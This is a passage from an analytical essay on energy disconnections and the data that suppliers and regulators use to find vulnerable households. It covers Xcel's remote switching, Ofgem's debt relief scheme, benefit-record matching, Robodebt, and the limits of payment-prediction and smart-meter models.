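Household B spent the last days before its deadline watching for a utility truck, not knowing whether the utility needed to send one. In much of the United States, utilities can disconnect a home remotely. Xcel began doing so in Minnesota in May 2023, after the state regulator let it stop sending an employee to each home. In 2024 Xcel disconnected 52,549 households there from electricity or gas, more than three times as many as in 2019, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Xcel is cutting power to Minnesota homes in record numbers* (2025).

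Much of that rise could have come from debt. The average overdue balance nearly doubled from $270 after 2019, and federal help with heating bills shrank in 2023. Other large utilities in the state also disconnected more customers than before the pandemic. The share of eligible customers whom Xcel disconnected, the second term in the equation above, rose from less than 10% to 29%. More debt makes more customers eligible, but doesn't by itself explain this increase.

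Costs offer an explanation. Suppose a company disconnects a customer only when it expects to gain from doing so:

$$qB > c$$

Here $B$ is the overdue balance, $q$ is the share of it that a disconnection would bring in, and $c$ is the cost of disconnecting. If $q$ is 20% and a visit costs $60, disconnecting a customer is worth the cost only if they owe more than $300. If a remote command costs $2, the threshold falls to $10. These figures are invented, but the newspaper reports the same effect at Xcel, which now disconnects customers whose debts were once too small to justify a visit. The cost of a visit had protected these customers, although nobody intended it to. Xcel has since agreed to a written rule against disconnecting anyone who owes less than $300.

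The case still covers only one company before and after a change, when much else was also changing. MPR News' *As costs rise, number of Minnesotans losing heat, electricity spikes* (2024) noted that the state's rural electricity cooperatives had seen no big increase, but their customers may differ from Xcel's in many ways. A better test would compare Xcel with utilities whose customers' debts grew as fast but which still sent someone to the door. Remote switching probably increased disconnections in Minnesota, but nobody has established by how much.

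Xcel argues that few customers answered the door anyway, that a last phone call and voicemail work better, and that the new meters let it restore power faster. Faster restoration is a real benefit, but the point about unanswered doors is weaker, given how often British Gas's agents found a vulnerability at the door.

Some American utilities also rank accounts by risk to decide whose power to cut sooner. The Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises energy regulators, wants to end this "opaque" practice, along with reconnection fees where smart meters have made reconnection almost free.

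### What happens when the power goes off

Carley lists the consequences that people report in surveys: deeper debt, dangerous heat or cold, accidents with improvised heating, loss of their homes and, in a few cases, death. It is hard to tell how much of this harm disconnection causes, because illness and poverty lead to unpaid bills and also damage health on their own. Researchers would need to compare disconnected households with others that were just as ill and poor but kept their power, and very little of the evidence comes from such comparisons.

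The evidence on temperature is stronger, but less direct. Cicala cites research showing that access to heating and cooling affects death rates. Heat also leads to later disconnections. *Low income households more likely to have power disconnected after hot summers*, from the UCLA Institute of the Environment and Sustainability, describes a study by UCLA researchers of the accounts of 300,000 low-income households in Southern California from 2012 to 2017. Each extra day of 95°F (35°C) or more added $1.60 to an average summer bill of about $102, so ten such days would add 16%. Some households that ran up these bills later lost their power.

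Rules based on the day's temperature can keep the air conditioning on during a heatwave, but they do not deal with the bill that arrives afterwards. California's regulator adopted a stricter rule of this kind in 2026, although utilities had called its 90-degree threshold "overbroad", according to Local News Matters (2026).

Other households avoid disconnection by giving up necessities such as food or medicine to pay the energy bill, and their supplier would see only that they had paid. *Addressing energy insecurity* reports that tenants, families with children and people in draughty homes were more likely to do this. Homes with more children were less likely to be kept at unsafe temperatures, perhaps because parents cut back on something else first.

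The danger is more immediate for people who use powered medical equipment. The New York City study *Electricity inaccessibility across historically redlined and present-day disadvantaged areas* gives the example of nebulisers, which turn medicine into a mist that patients inhale. The study covers power cuts and energy insecurity in general, but a nebuliser stops working whatever the reason for losing power. A disconnection can also last longer than a fault, because the customer has to find money before the power is restored.

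Getting the power back can be expensive. Casie Lowen, a mother in St Paul, fell behind after health problems and a separation, and Xcel cut off her electricity in May 2025. The food in her fridge spoiled, and she ran an extension cord into the hallway to save a freezer full of meat. Her lease required her to have power, so she also risked eviction. Xcel wanted $450, which she told The Minnesota Star Tribune she lived on for a month. She found government help, agreed to a payment plan and had power again after about a day.

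The EIA's data would count Lowen's case as one disconnection and one reconnection, the same as that of a family who went away for the weekend and paid on Monday. Xcel for a time required customers to pay half of what they owed before reconnecting them. Consumer groups objected that this was too much, and Xcel has since reduced the down payments. If a household borrows to make such a payment, the company's records will show a recovered debt, even though the household may owe just as much to someone else.

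### Two deaths

On 29 May 2007, a contractor for Mercury Energy disconnected the electricity at the Auckland home of Folole Muliaga, a schoolteacher with serious heart and lung disease. Her oxygen machine stopped, and she died within hours. Mercury said it had not known that anyone in the house depended on medical equipment. Her family said they had told the contractor about the machine, and that he could see the tube in her nose. A coroner later found that the disconnection had contributed to her death. Her death led to New Zealand's protections for medically dependent consumers.

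Eleven years later, on 5 July 2018, the utility PSE&G cut off power to Linda Daniels's home in Newark, New Jersey. She was 68 and receiving hospice care for heart failure. The temperature was above 90°F, and she lost her air conditioning as well as her oxygen machine. She died the same day. PSE&G said nobody had told it about her condition before the disconnection. Her family said they had paid $500 two days earlier and had called the company repeatedly on the day of the disconnection to ask for the power back.

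If both companies were right about their records, both women were false negatives. New Jersey responded with Linda's Law, which tries to fill the gap in the records by requiring electric utilities to ask customers whether they use life-sustaining equipment. It also restricts disconnection for those who do.

But if the families were right, somebody acting for each company learned about the oxygen machine in time to act. Mercury's contractor could have left the power on, and PSE&G could have restored it. Better records would help in such cases, and so would a rule that anyone who hears about an oxygen machine must stop or reverse the disconnection at once and check the claim later. If the claim turned out to be false, the company would lose a few days of unpaid electricity.

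With remote switching, no contractor would be there to see a tube, but the company could restore the supply in minutes if someone authorised to do so answered the phone.

### From rates to individual decisions

A supplier could use group disconnection rates to decide which households to protect. If Xcel had stopped all disconnections in the tenth of Minnesota areas with the most people of colour, it would have prevented only about 28% of its disconnections between 2017 and 2019, assuming the areas were of equal size. The other nine tenths contained many more households. Within the protected areas, about 967 of every 1,000 households would have kept their power in a given year without this protection. A neighbourhood's disconnection rate is therefore a poor guide to which households will lose power, and a worse guide to which would be harmed by losing it.

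Group rates are better suited to checking an existing system. If a supplier's disconnections rise sharply in one district, or every April, somebody can ask why. Regulators could learn more by requiring companies to publish the numbers of eligible and disconnected customers in each area.

None of these studies estimates how much worse off a household like Dawn's would be if its supplier cut off the heating instead of collecting the debt slowly. A researcher with access to hospital records might be able to measure an average effect using Xcel's new $300 limit, by comparing customers who owe $290 with those who owe $310. The two groups are probably much alike, but Xcel can disconnect only the second. The result would apply to people with small debts in Minnesota, and a supplier could not use it to identify which of them had an oxygen machine.

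## How well do registers and benefit records identify vulnerable people?

A supplier looking for customers who depend on an oxygen machine usually starts with existing records. It has its own Priority Services Register, and government departments have records of who receives benefits and roughly what kind of home they live in. Officials and companies created these records mostly for other purposes, so a supplier that uses them to decide whom to spare from enforcement is relying on proxies for vulnerability.

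### The Priority Services Register

The register gives customers free services such as warnings of planned power cuts, bills in large print or braille, and extra help in an emergency. It is open to everyone over State Pension age, people with a disability or long-term illness, and families with a child of five or under. People can also join temporarily, for example while recovering from an operation. Each supplier keeps its own register and exchanges entries with the company that runs the local cables.

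Customers generally have to ask to join. Ofgem's *Join your supplier’s Priority Services Register* tells them to contact their supplier, which is easy for a well-organised pensioner but much harder for somebody who owes money and dreads the supplier's calls. A vulnerable customer must have heard of the register and explain her situation, an adviser must record it correctly, and the entry must stay on the register until the supplier needs it. If, to use invented figures, each step succeeds for 80% of the people who reach it, the register will include only $0.8^4$, or about 41%, of the people it should. If only half of those in debt are willing to explain their situation, it will include $0.5 \times 0.8^3$, or about 26%, of them. Whatever the true figures, this reluctance is likely to make the register least complete among people on the debt path.

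Roughly a quarter of electricity customers were on the register in the early 2020s, according to suppliers' returns to Ofgem, and the share has probably grown since. Many more could join. Ofgem's *Debt Relief Scheme - Impact Assessment* (2025), which examines a plan to cancel old energy debts, cites a survey in which 42% of prepayment customers, 28% of customers who pay each bill as it arrives and 29% of those who pay by direct debit said that someone in their household had a long-term disability or illness. These households alone would make up more than a quarter of customers, and people can also join because of their age or a young child. Public Finance's *NAO tasks regulators to step us as energy debt soars* (2026) reports that the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that millions of people also miss out on support with essential bills.

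The register also includes many people who need no protection from debt collectors. A 70-year-old retired solicitor with a large pension qualifies because of her age, and may have joined to get a warning before power cuts. In the survey that Ofgem cites, 68% of households with a vulnerability struggled with their energy bills at least sometimes, but so did 62% of all households. On this evidence, having some vulnerability is a weak predictor of whether a household can pay, although a stricter question than "at least sometimes" might separate the groups better.

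Growth in the register can weaken the priority it is supposed to give, depending on how companies use it. Suppose a storm cuts off 20,000 homes and the network company can visit 500 before dark. If the register covers 10% of homes, 2,000 of the affected households are on it, and the company can visit a quarter of them. If it covers 30%, the company can visit only one in twelve. If the company chose among them at random, a man on a ventilator who was registered all along would be only a third as likely to get a visit. But each entry has a code for the customer's need, so the company can send engineers to people on ventilators first. Growth does harm mainly when a program reduces these codes to a single yes or no.

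A debt system can make the same mistake by blocking enforcement against everybody on the register. This spares the solicitor as well as the man on the ventilator, and staff under pressure to collect debts may get used to overriding the block. Using only the medical codes would avoid that, but the supplier would then depend on those codes being accurate.

Entries also go out of date as people recover, move house, change supplier or die. If nobody checks, the register will still list people who no longer need help and omit some who now do. In the OVO case that closed in June 2026, Ofgem found that the company had failed to maintain its register. A supplier can also lose information before it reaches the register, as British Gas did when it failed to record vulnerability.

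### Benefits as a proxy for being unable to pay

Benefit records don't depend on what a customer tells her supplier, and Ofgem chose them for its Debt Relief Scheme. The scheme would cancel debts of £100 or more that households built up between April 2022 and March 2024, when energy prices were exceptionally high. Ofgem first proposed it in December 2024.

Ofgem's *Debt Relief Scheme* (2025), the consultation on the detailed design, split the scheme into two phases. Phase 1 was for customers who receive means-tested benefits, which the government pays only to people with low incomes and limited savings. Suppliers would identify them by matching customer lists against Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) records. Phase 2 was for people who don't receive these benefits but still can't repay. Suppliers would find them by assessing their income and spending.

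Matching suppliers' customers to benefit records means that most people don't have to fill in a form. The DWP has already checked their incomes, and suppliers already match data with it for the £150 Warm Home Discount. An assessment of income and spending would be more accurate for some people, but it takes an adviser's time, and charities warned that they were short of advisers in winter.

Ofgem estimated that Phase 1 would cover about a third of customers with eligible debt. According to its impact assessment, the poorest 30% of households owe about 60% of that debt, or about £1.5 billion of a total of roughly £2.5 billion. Customers on means-tested benefits owe £905 million. Even if all of that were owed by the poorest 30%, about £600 million, or two fifths of those households' debt, would fall outside Phase 1.

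Both inputs are uncertain. Ofgem derived the 60% from 24 model household types, grouped by features such as income, age and heating fuel, rather than from individual debtors' incomes. It estimated the £905 million from suppliers' data on Warm Home Discount customers, assuming that 2.5 times as many households received means-tested benefits and that the additional households had similar debts. But the gap is large enough that a moderate error in either figure would not eliminate it.

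Benefit records miss some vulnerable people who earn slightly too much to claim, and others who are entitled to a benefit but don't claim it. In the early 2020s, DWP estimates suggested that around a third of pensioner households entitled to Pension Credit were not receiving it. They may not know about it, or may find the form too difficult. A proxy based on receiving a benefit therefore misses some of the same people as the Priority Services Register does.

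The match can also fail for someone who does claim, because it finds only people named on the energy bill. If Dawn received Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, but her energy account was still in her late husband's name, the DWP's computer would find no match. Some suppliers asked Ofgem to include everyone in the home who received a benefit. Ofgem replied that the DWP had no other way to tell which supplier a claimant used, and that developing one was too much for a one-off scheme.

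Timing causes another error. The scheme covers debts from 2022 to 2024, but Ofgem planned to use benefit records from August 2025 and early 2026. A man who was out of work in 2023 and found a poorly paid job in 2025 might still owe £2,000 and fail the test. A woman who received benefits in August 2025 and started a well-paid job a month later would pass it. The record would no longer reflect her present income, which probably matters more than her past income because the question is whether she can repay now.

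Wrongly including a customer who could have paid would add less to other customers' bills than the full debt. Under the scheme, they would reimburse suppliers only for the part of the debt that suppliers had not already set aside as a likely loss. In Ofgem's scenarios, this is about 28p for each £1 written off, so cancelling a £1,000 debt would add about £280 to other people's bills, plus administration. Customers are already paying for much of the rest through an allowance for bad debt in Ofgem's price cap. The added cost is this low because the debts are old and suppliers expect to recover little of them. Exempting someone who has just missed a first payment would cost a larger share of the debt.

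### What customers have to do

Ofgem proposed that even correctly matched customers would have to show they were "engaged" before their debt was cancelled. Anyone who had made a payment in the latest billing period would qualify automatically. Others would have to make a first payment on a repayment plan, accept a referral to a debt charity, or start paying through Fuel Direct, which takes the money from their benefits.

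Ofgem wanted the scheme to bring customers back into contact with suppliers and avoid rewarding people for not paying. Some suppliers wanted stricter conditions, such as six months of payments. Several charities feared that any demanding condition would exclude people whose mental health kept them from making contact, and one supplier warned that customers might go without energy to afford the payment. Ofgem set no minimum payment and kept the charity referral for people who could pay nothing. This addresses part of the objection, but customers still have to respond to their supplier.

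This condition may exclude more people than the benefit test wrongly leaves out. Ofgem expected to cancel the debts on between 280,000 and 400,000 of the 706,000 accounts in Phase 1, so between 43% and 60% of the correctly matched accounts would get no debt relief. Prepayment customers count as engaged if they top up, so someone who could not afford to top up at all during the billing period, and spent it without power, would not qualify automatically.

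StepChange (2026) pointed out that Ofgem itself describes vulnerable customers as less able to engage with their supplier. The charity objected that Ofgem's draft guidance required suppliers to make only two attempts to contact people about the scheme. Suppliers must normally make ten attempts before forcing a customer onto prepayment. Consumer Scotland, Scotland's official consumer body, noted that a supplier could meet the draft duty by writing to customers on the last day, and proposed a deadline 60 days before applications closed.

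### From 195,000 customers to 2.4 million

In October 2025, Ofgem announced that the first phase could help around 195,000 customers and write off up to £500 million. A year later, BriefTea's *2.4 Million Households Could Have Energy Debts Wiped*, a short summary of a report in The Independent, put the number at "up to 2.4 million households", more than twelve times as many, with £2.47 billion of arrears.

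The scheme has probably not grown by nearly that much. The larger number matches a total in Ofgem's impact assessment from November 2025:

| Group | Accounts | Eligible debt |
|---|---|---|
| On means-tested benefits (Phase 1) | 706,000 | £905 million |
| Of these, expected to receive relief | 280,000–400,000 | £312–473 million |
| Everyone else with eligible debt (Phase 2) | about 1.7 million | about £1.6 billion |
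| Both phases together | about 2.4 million | about £2.5 billion |

The 2.4 million therefore appears to be every account with debt from the crisis, whether or not its holder could repay. The 195,000 was an estimate of the people who would benefit from the first phase. In September 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the government aimed to eliminate between £500 million and £1 billion of the £2.47 billion debt, or at most about 40%, according to Hansard's *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026), the official record of the debate.

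The word "households" may also be wrong, because some households may have been counted twice. Under Ofgem's definition, a customer who buys gas and electricity from one supplier has a single account. But Ofgem also counts 53.7 million domestic accounts in Great Britain, nearly two for every household, which makes sense only if it counted the two fuels separately. If it counted debts the same way, 2.4 million accounts could belong to as few as 1.2 million households. This would also explain why the figure was 195,000 customers in October 2025 but at least 280,000 accounts a month later.

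Ofgem had hoped to begin the debt write-off scheme in early 2026, but the DWP could not legally share benefit records with suppliers for this purpose. The regulations to allow the sharing were still in draft in September, when the minister said officials were working out the scheme's detailed design. Clarke (2026), in *Household energy debt write-off scheme planned for early next year*, reported at the end of October that Ofgem and the government expected to start in early 2027, and Debt Justice gives the date as spring.

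The test may also extend beyond means-tested benefits. According to BriefTea, pensioners and people who claim disability benefits can qualify too. A charity had asked Ofgem to add disability benefits in 2025. Adding them would bring in disabled people who earn slightly too much for means-tested help, but also some with high incomes, because the main disability benefits don't depend on income. It would also create a practical problem in Scotland, where a separate agency, Social Security Scotland, pays them. Consumer Scotland had already urged Ofgem to involve that agency in the second phase, so that Scottish customers would not miss out because the DWP lacked their records.

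### The Warm Home Discount

Ofgem at first considered identifying people for debt relief through suppliers' Warm Home Discount records, which were ready to use. Most people in England and Wales receive the discount automatically, but many working-age people in Scotland had to apply to their supplier for it. Consumer Scotland warned that anyone who had missed the discount would also miss debt relief, even if they had the same income and benefits as someone who received both.

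The Scottish records could also have let in people who don't receive means-tested benefits, since suppliers may accept applicants on other grounds. Ofgem fixed both errors by telling suppliers not to use these records and planning a separate match with the DWP. The errors arose because Ofgem was about to use one scheme's list of successful applicants to measure poverty for another scheme.

The English and Welsh version had a problem of its own. Until 2022, many working-age households there also had to apply, and money could run out before everyone eligible received a rebate. The government replaced applications with an automatic test. Pensioners who received the Guarantee Credit part of Pension Credit qualified without any further condition. Other people on low incomes qualified only if a formula estimated that their home was expensive to heat:

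$$B \land \left[\hat{c}(\text{type}, \text{age}, \text{floor area}) \ge \tau\right]$$

Here $B$ means that the household received a qualifying means-tested benefit, $\hat{c}$ is the home's estimated energy cost, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Officials took the three facts about each property mainly from the Valuation Office Agency, which values homes for council tax. They estimated missing facts statistically.

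The test was a reasonable way to share out a limited budget, because a large Victorian house usually costs more to heat than a small modern flat. It also meant that most people no longer had to fill in a form. But the formula estimated the cost of heating a typical home of the same type, age and size, so a household in an old house with new insulation could receive £150, while one in a small flat with expensive electric heaters could receive nothing. The formula also didn't include any information about the people living there. A woman who stayed at home all day and ran a dialysis machine got the same score as a neighbour who was out at work.

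Dawn would probably have lost out, because small flats tended to score low and the formula did not measure damp or a child's asthma. Under the old system, disability benefits that did not depend on income could help a person qualify. These no longer counted, so some disabled people lost out too.

A household could ask a helpline to correct the recorded facts about its home, but if those facts were right, it could not get the discount by showing what it spent on heating. For a household near the threshold, a few square metres could determine whether it received the discount. The records could also be out of date, because an extension or a conversion into flats might not reach the official data for years.

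In 2025 the government dropped the property test, starting the following winter. It argued that the test had excluded many low-income households who were also struggling with their bills, and that people found it hard to understand why a neighbour qualified and they did not. According to Ofgem, the change extended the discount to 2.7 million more households. GOV.UK's guidance page *Help with your energy bills* (2023, updated September 2026) lists two ways to qualify for the £150 for winter 2025–26, receiving the Guarantee Credit or having a low income, and neither depends on the type of home.

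Dropping the heating-cost test removed one source of false negatives but added false positives, because some households whose homes are cheap to heat now get help with heating. People who fail the benefit test still don't get the rebate. The government could accept more false positives partly because a wrongly paid rebate costs only £150, whereas a supplier that wrongly exempts someone from enforcement may lose several thousand pounds.

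Officials still want to combine records. According to Hansard, the regulations that would allow debt relief would also support a project to bring together data on earnings, benefits and energy use so that the government can identify households in fuel poverty. Data on actual energy use would correct some of the formula's mistakes, but it could introduce others, because a family that can't afford to turn the heating on would appear to have a home that is cheap to heat.

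### Robodebt's vulnerability indicator

In the scheme the public called Robodebt, the Australian government relied on a flag to protect people from automated debt collection. From 2015, the welfare agency Centrelink compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records to find overpayments. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

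Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half while truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. She would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits and would have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years before.

Centrelink already had a marker called the vulnerability indicator. Officials had designed it mainly for jobseekers, so that staff would hesitate before penalising someone who missed an appointment because of homelessness, mental illness or a recent release from prison. At first, the department also used it to keep some people out of the automated debt process. This seemed reasonable, because a person too ill to attend an appointment may also be too ill to find old payslips.

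The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that many vulnerable people had no indicator of vulnerability on their records and went through the same process as everyone else. Staff could add the indicator only if they knew about the problem, and they had little reason to ask people who were no longer looking for work. Many of the debts were years old, and some of the people had stopped claiming benefits. The system did not distinguish people who were too unwell to reply from people who had no evidence to offer, and treated both as having accepted the averaged income figure.

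Britain's silent household at least gets a visit before its supplier imposes prepayment. Centrelink's system could raise a debt without anyone meeting the person.

The exemption was also easy to withdraw. As savings fell short of the budget, officials made plans to include groups they had left out as too sensitive. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency document its exclusions clearly and consult advocacy groups before removing one. A supplier's hard constraint needs similar protection, because a manager who can remove it during a bad quarter can trade it off against other goals.

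Even a perfect indicator would have left the scheme's main fault in place, because Centrelink would still have sent unlawful demands to people who were not vulnerable. The government conceded in 2019 that it had no legal basis for debts that rested only on averaged income, and the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". An energy supplier risks a smaller version of this mistake whenever it asks whether a customer is vulnerable before checking that an estimated bill is right.

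## Can payment and energy-use data reveal vulnerability?

Registers and benefit records depend on somebody having told a supplier or an official about a problem. Suppliers also have data that doesn't depend on anyone reporting a problem. Payment records show which bills are late, smart meters show how much energy a home uses and when prepaid credit runs out, and contact logs show who has stopped answering. Any of these can be a sign of trouble, but they can also have harmless causes.

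### Missed payments

A late bill looks the same in the accounts whether the customer couldn't pay, forgot or chose not to. Payment history helps a little. If a customer had paid every bill until her husband died, a program that looked for sudden changes might flag her, but it would also flag people whose bank cards had expired. Payment records also can't show missed bills for a household that prepays and has no old debt, even if it can afford very little energy.

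Some companies try to predict late payment with "propensity-to-pay" models. *Propensity-to-Pay* (Bashar, Astin-Walmsley and colleagues, 2020), an early example for energy bills, used the records of a utility in Queensland, Australia. Two of the four researchers worked for the energy group that funded the study. The team wanted to find customers heading for hardship early enough to offer them a payment plan, and also to reduce bad debt.

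When the company issues a bill, their models predict whether the customer will pay it by the due date. The outcome a model is trained to predict is called the label, and here it is 1 if the customer paid on time and 0 otherwise. The models use 34 inputs, including the customer's age range, the age of the account, the billing dates and the distance from a town. Eight of them are census figures for the neighbourhood, such as median income and rent. The researchers trained seven models on the older 80% of 5.05 million bills and tested them on the most recent 20%, which is close to how a company would use them.

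The most accurate model correctly classified 68.4% of the test bills. Guessing "paid on time" for every bill would have been right 58.5% of the time. Another model, a neural network, was better at finding late payers. It caught 74% of the late bills but also wrongly flagged 41% of the bills paid on time.

The researchers had chosen a sample with nearly equal numbers of late and punctual payments, which was not typical of the company's customers. If only 100 of every 1,000 bills were late and the network's error rates stayed the same, the network would flag 74 of the late bills and 366 of the 900 punctual ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. That may be accurate enough for deciding whom to send a friendly text message, but not whose meter to switch.

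One of the seven models also estimated its own uncertainty. An ordinary neural network has fixed internal numbers, called parameters, and gives one answer for each bill. In a Bayesian neural network, each parameter has a range of plausible values. Bashar and colleagues ran theirs 100 times for each bill, drawing a new set of parameters $\theta_s$ each time:

$$p_s = P(\text{paid on time} \mid x, \theta_s), \qquad s = 1, \dots, 100$$

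Here $x$ stands for the 34 facts. The median of the 100 answers is the prediction, and their spread shows how far to trust it. If the answers all lie near 0.9, the customer will probably pay. If they run from 0.2 to 0.99, the median might still be 0.9, but the company could treat the case as undecided and ask a person to review it. This is useful, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. But the spread only measures uncertainty about whether the customer will pay on time. The answers could all lie near 0.9 for a woman who does pay, but only by going without food.

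Newer work has mostly kept the same goal. *Arrears behavior prediction of power users based on BP neural network* (2025) presents early warning of arrears as a way for power companies to manage their own risk. Du (2026) proposes a framework that combines several data sources with machine learning to control electricity billing risks. But a supplier could reduce its own risk by pressing hardest on the customers who most fear disconnection.

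Very high accuracy can also mean that the outcome was easy to predict. Arsénio, Raimundo and Pavia (2026), in *Anticipating Financial Risk*, report 99% for a model of debt repayment at a Portuguese telecoms company. They used a single snapshot of accounts from December 2023, and one of the strongest predictors was whether a customer's service had been deactivated. Companies often deactivate a service because the customer hasn't paid, so the model may partly have detected defaults that the company had already acted on. The researchers removed variables that directly revealed the outcome, but acknowledge that only a test on later data could fully rule this out, and they had none. The Australian study did test on later bills, which may explain much of the gap between 68% and 99%.

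### Why predicting payment is not predicting harm

A better model would predict payment more accurately, but it would still predict payment. The table shows four invented households.

| | Comes to harm | Comes to no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays on time** | A man who skips meals to pay the bill | A couple with a good income |
| **Pays late** | Dawn, grieving and short of money | A couple who throw the letters away |

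A propensity-to-pay model learns to separate households that pay from those that don't (the table's rows), but to protect people, a supplier needs to separate vulnerable households from the rest (its columns). Even a perfect payment model would group Dawn with the careless couple and miss the hungry man, because he pays his bills.

Some facts may predict a lower risk of late payment but a higher risk of harm. The woman with the oxygen machine may be more likely than most to pay, but also far more likely to be harmed if her supply goes off. If a supplier used the risk of late payment as a proxy for the risk of harm, adding the machine to the model's inputs would improve its predictions of payment but make it worse at finding people in danger. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a 2024 paper on models trained on imperfect labels, gives a general rule that designers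 should leave out a fact if, after allowing for the other inputs, it is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the real goal in the other. To apply this rule, they need some evidence about the real goal.

A few researchers have tried to predict something closer to harm. Hussein, Taraghi Nazloo and Musilek (2026) use 15 years of household data to estimate each household's chance of falling into energy poverty, roughly the inability to get or afford enough energy. They argue that the usual measures miss people because those measures describe a single moment. Pant, Reza and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Enabled Early Warning System for Financial Distress*, predict financial distress directly, but from only 750 households followed for 13 months. The most important inputs to their model included swings in inflation and demand for information technology. A supplier might use such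 figures to anticipate a bad winter, but couldn't use them to tell which of two neighbours will struggle, because inflation is the same for both.

### Low consumption

A home may use little energy because it is well insulated, because its occupants are thrifty, or because they can't afford to heat it. A common measure of energy poverty counts a household as poor if it spends more than 10% of its income on energy, so it can miss families who spend less than that because they can't afford to heat their homes.

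Cong, Nock and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling hidden energy poverty using the energy equity gap*, looked for households like this in Arizona, where saving energy often means going without air conditioning. They had four years of hourly electricity readings for about 6,000 homes and a survey of the occupants. For each home, they fitted a curve relating daily electricity use $E$ to the average outdoor temperature $T$, after allowing for prices, holidays, the day of the week and the month:

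$$E = a + bT + cT^2, \qquad T^* = -\frac{b}{2c}$$

A household's electricity use is lowest at $T^*$, the "inflection temperature", which the researchers take as the point where the household starts cooling its home. They then found the median $T^*$ for each income group. The poorest group's median was 4.7°F to 7.5°F (2.6°C to 4.2°C) higher than the richest group's, depending on the year. The researchers call this difference the energy equity gap.

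They also used the method to classify individual homes. A household is "energy-poor" if its inflection temperature is above 78°F, a recommended indoor setting for government buildings. It is "energy-insecure" if its inflection temperature is below that but more than two gaps above the richest group's median. In 2015–16, 86 of 4,577 households were energy-poor and 214 were energy-insecure, while 141 spent at least 10% of their income on energy. Nine of the 300 energy-poor or energy-insecure households also spent that much, three of them energy-poor and six energy-insecure. The paper's abstract reports an overlap of only three households because it counts only the energy-poor.

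People who ration electricity have smaller bills and so are less likely to reach 10%, which helps explain the small overlap. A supplier or government using only the income-based measure would therefore miss nearly everyone who appears to be rationing.

It is less clear how many of these households are in difficulty. Of the 86 energy-poor households, 72 had incomes too high for the main federal scheme that helps with energy bills. The other 14 (16%) qualified, hardly more than the 15% of all households in the data. Under the higher income limit of a federal insulation scheme, 38% of the energy-poor households qualified, compared with 26% of all households, so low income seems to play some part. Cong and colleagues suggest that some of the better-off households have little left after paying high rents or mortgages. Others may prefer warmer rooms, as the researchers note older people may, but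 they had no indoor temperatures to check. Even thermostat readings wouldn't show which households prefer the heat, because people set their thermostats with the bill in mind.

Like Ofgem's comparison with a "typical" customer, the classification is flawed because it measures households against a benchmark that can move. In the last year of the study, the energy equity gap widened by 44%, yet the share of households counted as energy-insecure fell from 12.6% to 1.6%. The category starts two gaps above the richest group, so a wider gap raises the threshold.

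A British supplier would need to adapt the method to heating, which mostly uses gas, and look for homes that wait unusually long to turn it on in autumn. Cong and colleagues left heating for later work. The results could help a supplier decide whom to phone in October, but they would be weak evidence about any one home, since a household might turn the heating on late because it is poor or because the home is well insulated.

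### A similar mistake in American health care

A study of American hospitals shows how a measure based on spending can fail even when the predictions are accurate. Many health systems use software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra care, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that scored patients by the predicted cost of their care and did not use race as an input.

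The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both races. In the middle of the range of scores, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the score where patients automatically qualified for extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference to barriers such as poverty and distrust that led Black patients to receive less treatment. Because the algorithm used cost to measure need, it underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

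Energy use can mislead in the same way. Suppose two households each need £150 of energy a month to stay warm, but one can afford only £75. A program that measured need by spending would rate the poorer household's need at half the other's, even if it predicted their spending perfectly. It would probably also predict that the poorer household would pay a £75 bill on time.

According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), a conventional evaluation would have missed the mistake in the hospital program because it would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The researchers found the mistake because they could compare the program's scores with diagnoses and blood tests. They then trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups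 of chronic illness. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Testing a label may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, used records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to compare cost with measures of illness and help choose the fairer label. An energy supplier would find even a small test harder, because its records show what customers paid and used, but not whether anyone was cold or ill. To check its scores, it would need to link a sample of accounts to health records or ask some customers.

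### Self-disconnection

A household that self-disconnects has already lost gas or electricity it probably needs, so self-disconnection is a much more direct sign of harm than a late bill. But only smart prepayment meters report it, so the data misses a family that pays by bill and turns off the heating to save money.

In meter data, an empty home can look like one whose occupants can't afford to top up. If a tenant moves out or spends a month in hospital, the prepaid credit may run out and the meter will record a loss of supply that harms nobody. Zhang, Qiu and Nock, in *Characterization and determinants of energy poverty disconnections using smart meter data*, tried to separate these cases using hourly readings from 5,318 homes in the south-western United States over 34 months. They removed regional power cuts, temporary interruptions and periods when the occupants were away, and treated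 the remaining disconnections as caused by energy poverty. These lasted longer in poorer households and were most likely in mobile homes.

That pattern suggests that the method finds real hardship, though meter readings can't confirm the reason in any one home. The homes that are hardest to interpret are likely to be the most worrying. If only a fridge is running, the occupants might be on holiday, or they might have switched off everything else to make £5 last until Friday. Zhang and colleagues found that households that used less electricity had more of these disconnections, so a program that treated every low-use home as empty could exclude people at particular risk.

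British suppliers must monitor continuously for self-disconnection, but two large ones did this badly. Ofgem found that British Gas monitored smart and traditional prepayment meters in the same way, although smart meters offered more detailed data. British Gas also excluded some customers from monitoring, including people who had recently been in contact. This may have spared them a second call about the same problem, but someone who had called about a bill could still lose supply a few days later.

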